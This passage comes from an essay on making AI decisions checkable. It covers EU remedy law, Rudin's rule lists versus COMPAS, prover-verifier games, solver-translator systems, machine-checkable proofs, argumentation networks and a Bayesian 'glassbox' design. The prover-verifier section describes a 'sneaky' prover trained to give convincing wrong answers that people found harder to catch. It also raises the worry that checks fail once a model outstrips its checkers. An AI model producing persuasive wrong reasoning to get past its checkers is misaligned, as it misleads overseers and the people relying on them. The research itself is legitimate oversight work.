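EU law has occasionally gone further and treated opacity as a reason not to use a system. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case that Górski cites, the Court of Justice considered automated checks on air passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. The directive required the authorities to set their criteria in advance, and the Court held that this ruled out self-learning systems that could change the criteria without human review. It added that opaque technology might make it impossible to find out why a program had flagged a passenger, which could deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court.

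The ruling depended partly on the wording of that directive, so it does not ban opaque AI elsewhere. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees the right to an effective remedy whenever authorities act under EU law. Someone who loses a benefit or a residence permit because of an opaque system could argue that a true counterfactual and a table of error rates are not enough, because neither allows a court to decide whether the authority had a lawful reason.

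## Designs that make decisions easier to check

A law can require an explanation of a decision, but it cannot make the system behind the decision easier to understand. Some researchers therefore want developers to build systems that a less capable reader can check. That reader might be a patient, a judge or a smaller computer program.

### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones after the fact. Developers make a model interpretable by restricting its form, for example to a few rules, so that people can see how it reaches a decision by reading the model, without a separate explanation.

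Rudin's main example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest if any of these rules applies:

1. The defendant is male and aged 18 to 20.
2. The defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
3. The defendant has more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules had similar error rates to COMPAS, the secret program that scored Eric Loomis. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. If staff enter each piece wrongly 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). If staff enter only age, sex and prior offences, about 3% of forms will contain an error, and defendants can check all three entries themselves.

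Defendants can also dispute the rules. The first rule predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a woman of the same age with no record, and a court would have to decide whether that difference is lawful. A readable model can still be unfair, but the unfairness is much easier to find.

The rules came from an algorithm called CORELS, which looks for the list that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules

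If *λ* is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list can take a lot of computation, although CORELS needed less than a minute for the Broward County data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, found that methods designed to produce small models took significantly longer to train.

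COMPAS is a fairly easy model to match, however. Rudin acknowledges that experts designed it without machine learning, and that people could probably understand it if the company published it. The comparison shows that the secrecy was unnecessary, but it doesn't show that three rules can match the best complex models.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, at least when the data consist of meaningful measurements such as age or blood pressure. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms varied in performance by no more than 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions significantly.

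Research on medical prediction partly supports this view. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviewed models that predict which stroke patients will not benefit from having a blocked artery reopened. It compared them by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. Regression models, which mostly add up weighted measurements, averaged 0.83. Machine-learning models averaged 0.81 but varied much more, from 0.65 to 0.98.

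Complex models may do better for other conditions. According to *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*, machine-learning models predicted early death from a tear in the body's main artery with a score of 0.891 on an equivalent scale, while conventional risk scores often range from 0.70 to 0.82. But the review reports a high risk of bias in the studies, so some of the advantage may not be real.

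The simplest models can also fail badly. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven datasets using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.224 and a decision tree 0.448, while XGBoost, an opaque model that combines many trees, scored 0.638. The paper's interpretable neural network scored 0.634. XGBoost outperformed this network on six of the seven datasets, by up to 0.064.

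A model may count as interpretable and still be too complicated to read. Additive models calculate a separate score for each feature or pair of features and add the scores up. Anyone can plot these scores, but Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that the plots are often so irregular that experts cannot compare them with what they know. Koike's model allows only a single smooth hill or valley for each pair. On a diabetes dataset, a version with 15 such shapes had an AUC of 0.824, compared with 0.831 and 0.832 for two less restricted models. On bicycle rentals, its typical error was about a third larger than that of the best additive model. The accuracy lost by making a model readable therefore depends on the problem, and a hospital has to measure it.

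Rudin suggests two laws governing opaque models. The stricter one would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The milder one would make companies report how accurate interpretable alternatives are, so that a hospital could see how much accuracy it gained by using an opaque model.

Readable models have been used in real decisions for much longer than any other design. Physicians have developed hundreds of scoring systems in which a doctor adds up a few points to estimate a patient's risk. CORELS learned its rules from real criminal records, but Rudin does not report a trial in which judges used them.

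### Why language models are harder to replace

Rudin's argument is strongest for data that fit in a table. The model in the Boston emergency study worked from unstructured hospital notes, where doctors can describe the same symptom in dozens of ways. Before a rule list could use those notes, someone would have to turn them into columns, and that person might leave out the detail that pointed to the diagnosis.

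*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) similarly says that additive models remain competitive on tables, especially small ones, but that deep neural networks generally do best where data are plentiful. Leonelli (2026) writes in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Rudin's stricter law would not affect a language model if no readable model could do the same job.

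### Prover-verifier games

Developers can instead train a language model to write answers that a weaker reader can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, even when the answers were right. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

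The researchers then set up a game in which a large model, the prover, writes solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each is to be correct. They know the right answers and use them to train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. They tell the prover to write solutions that the verifier will score highly, which should be correct if its role is "helpful" and incorrect if its role is "sneaky". In each round, they train a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, so it learns to recognise the kinds of incorrect solutions that earlier verifiers scored highly.

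In the version that worked best, the prover's reward depends on *V*′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that problem.

| Solution | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, score above average | +*V*′ | −*V*′ |
| Incorrect, score above average | −*V*′ | +*V*′ |
| Any other solution | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover loses a point whenever the verifier finds its solution unconvincing, even if the solution is correct. This encourages clear writing, but it may also discourage effective methods that are hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy lost by training a model to be checkable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the checkable model's accuracy in that experiment as 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct.

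People could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and the helpful prover got more answers right. But the method depended on the gap in ability between the prover and the verifier. It worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, and failed when the verifier had a ten-thousandth. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the work at all. If so, training might not make a system's reasoning checkable once the system is far enough ahead of the people checking it.

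The game also produces a model, the sneaky prover, that is good at giving convincing wrong answers. People found its mistakes harder to spot as training went on, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A hospital would not want to use this model, since fluent explanations of wrong diagnoses already mislead people.

### Solving first and translating afterwards

Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check can make it less accurate. Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, then left it unchanged. A translator rewrote the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it, while a "sneaky" translator tried to write convincing proofs of wrong answers.

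The translators' joint objective is to maximise

*R* = ½ × average of [*r*(*v*, same answer as solver) + *r*(*v*′, wrong answer)]

Here *v* and *v*′ are the verifier's scores for the ordinary and sneaky translations. The reward *r* is always higher when a translator meets the condition in its bracket, and among translations that meet it, *r* rises with the score. The verifier's objective is to tell correct answers from incorrect ones in both kinds of translation.

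The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%, a difference of about one problem. When Kim and Lee trained a single model to solve problems and write convincing solutions at once, it got only 22.3% right. They acknowledge that its score may also have been lower because it could not work through the problem before writing its proof. Still, separating the two jobs almost eliminated the loss of accuracy in this experiment.

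A translator that has to defend whatever answer it receives could easily end up rationalising wrong answers. Kim and Lee try to prevent this by changing the reward when the solver is wrong, so that a translation that scores above average loses points in proportion to how convincing it is. But the penalty is weak with their settings, because comparing four translations at a time limits this loss to less than 2 points, while a translation that scores below average always loses 2. The translator therefore still does better with a fairly convincing defence of a wrong answer than with an unconvincing one.

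The main protection is the verifier, which is trained to reject wrong answers from both translators. The reward does not depend on whether the translation describes the solver's own reasoning. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the same answer as the solver, so a faithful translation in their sense could soundly justify the answer without explaining how the solver reached it.

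One of their examples also raises doubts about how easy the translations are to check. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem is to find the total. After eight rounds of training, the translator calculates that 3 × 42 = 126 and then gives the answer as 168. The sneaky translator does the same calculation but gives the answer as 126. The correct solution is shorter than it was before training, but it leaves out the addition of 42 and 126, the only step that would distinguish it from the wrong one. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

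Both experiments used only school mathematics, and both methods need problems with known answers. Medicine has some, such as diagnoses that a biopsy later confirmed, but law has few. If developers used past judgments as the answers, the verifier would learn to recognise arguments that judges have accepted, including any they should have rejected.

### Claims that software can check

In *Automation Without Understanding*, Park wants AI systems to back their critical claims with proofs that software can check, because a proof checker needs no training to resist persuasion. With such proofs, nobody would have to rely on the system's own explanation of why it is right.

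Suppose an AI system recommends 300 mg a day of an antibiotic for an 80-year-old man. His record gives his weight as 60 kg and his creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, as 1.0 mg per decilitre. The hospital's rules for this imaginary drug are 5 mg per kilogram, no more than 400 mg a day, and a kidney clearance of at least 40 millilitres a minute. A common formula estimates a man's clearance as

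(140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine) = (60 × 60)/72 = 50

The system could state four claims formally.

| Claim | What software can confirm | What it cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| The dose fits his weight | 5 × 60 = 300 | That he weighs 60 kg |
| The dose is within the limit | 300 is less than 400 | That the limit is safe for someone so frail |
| His kidneys can clear the drug | 50 is more than 40 | That the formula works for a man with little muscle, who produces less creatinine |
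| It has no known interaction with his medicines | The hospital's database lists none for the six drugs in his record | That he takes nothing else, or that the database is complete |

If a nurse typed 60 but the patient weighs 45 kg, the dose should be 225 mg. His estimated clearance would also fall to 37.5, so under the hospital's rules he should not receive the drug at all. The proofs would still be valid, because they show only what follows if he weighs 60 kg.

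The software also could not confirm that he has a bacterial infection, or that treating it is worth the side effects to him. Park warns that a valid proof may serve the wrong objective or answer a badly specified question. A superhuman diagnostic system would be most useful for identifying the infection, but in this example the infection is a premise, and a pharmacist could already check the arithmetic.

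The formal version may help most by separating the premises from the reasoning. A doctor given a short list of assumptions can check them by weighing the patient and asking what other medicines he takes. Doctors are more likely to forget these checks after reading a persuasive paragraph. The hospital would have to decide which claims the system must state, because a system that chose its own claims could prove only the easy ones. Park's essay is a policy proposal and reports no tests on medical or legal decisions.

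### Arguments that a party can attack

Legal disputes are mostly about premises and exceptions, so some researchers represent a case as a network of arguments. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) gives the example of a driver with a green light who hits a pedestrian.

| Label | Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The driver is at fault | D1 |
| D1 | The pedestrian is at fault | P1 |
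| D2 | The pedestrian crossed on a red light | P1 |
| P2 | The pedestrian is a child who does not understand traffic rules | D2 |
| D3 | The pedestrian ran out unpredictably | P1 |
| P3 | The driver had time to stop | D3 |
| D4 | The driver reacted as well as possible | P3, P4 |
| P4 | The driver was distracted | D4 |
| P5 | The driver was speeding | D1 |

A program can accept an argument only if it rejects every argument that attacks it. Nothing attacks P2 or P5, so it accepts both and rejects D2 and D1. The rest depends on whether the driver was distracted. If so, the program rejects D4, accepts P3, rejects D3 and concludes that the driver is at fault. If the driver reacted as well as possible, the program rejects P3, accepts D3 and rejects the pedestrian's claim.

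Prajescu and Confalonieri conclude that the pedestrian wins because the pedestrian's set of acceptable arguments is larger. This misreads the theory they use, in which a set is "preferred" if nobody can add another argument and still defend the whole set. The pedestrian's set of five arguments and the other side's set of four both meet that test. Always favoring the larger set would also let lawyers win cases by filing more arguments.

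The network is still useful because it shows the parties what to argue about. The driver gains nothing by proving again that the light was red, but phone records showing that nobody was using the phone could help decide the case. An appeal court could also see which attack the program had accepted and reverse that step alone. Some versions attach a value to each argument, such as fairness or customer protection, and let the court rank the values, so a losing party can object to the ranking.

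How far a network of arguments explains a decision depends on how the system uses it. If a language model decides first and then draws a network to support its decision, the network is only another justification. If the program calculates the result from the network, a reader can see how the result follows from the arguments, but someone still has to choose the arguments and decide which ones attack which. A model given that task could leave out the pedestrian's best point. Prajescu and Confalonieri illustrate the method with short invented disputes and call for further testing before courts use it.

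### The glassbox proposal

Leonelli's Glassbox Framework combines a language model with a Bayesian network, a readable diagram of facts and the probabilities that connect them. The language model reads the documents, and the network makes the inference. Experts or officials would set up the network before the system handled any cases.

In Leonelli's example, someone applies for a benefit. The language model finds strong evidence that the applicant is unemployed but unclear evidence about income. Because regular income would be surprising for an unemployed person, the network sends the model back to the bank statements and contracts. The second reading suggests that the applicant has no income, and the system produces this record.

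| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Unemployed | 0.91 |
| No regular income | 0.83 |
| Resident | 0.97 |
| Enough contributions | 0.88 |
| Eligible for the benefit | 0.87 |

The network combines the language model's output with the odds it already has. Suppose it starts with odds of 4 to 1 that an unemployed applicant has no regular income. If the model's reading of the bank statements is three times as likely when the applicant has no regular income as when they have one, the odds become 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%. A confident misreading would therefore shift the result but not decide it on its own. But the calculation needs that factor of three, and Leonelli writes that nobody yet knows how to derive such figures reliably from a language model's output.

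A refused applicant could dispute one line, for example by producing proof of more contributions. A reader can also question the record itself. If the law requires all four conditions, the chance of being eligible cannot exceed the chance of having no regular income, which is 0.83. The record gives 0.87, so either the network allows exceptions or the illustrative figures are inconsistent. Few people could find such a problem in a language model's internal calculations.

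Leonelli acknowledges several ways the design could fail. If the language model overlooks the relevant passage in a file, the network can reason correctly from the wrong facts. If officials misinterpret the law when they design the network, it will produce orderly records of unlawful decisions, and people may trust those records more because they look thorough. A network that learned from past refusals could repeat the mistakes in them.

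The framework is also only a proposal that Leonelli has not built, and the benefit application is hypothetical. It seems best suited to decisions for which a statute already lists the conditions. A diagnosis has no such list, and the network could use only the facts that its designers had thought to include. If a language model diagnosed patients better than doctors because it noticed other details, the network would discard those details.
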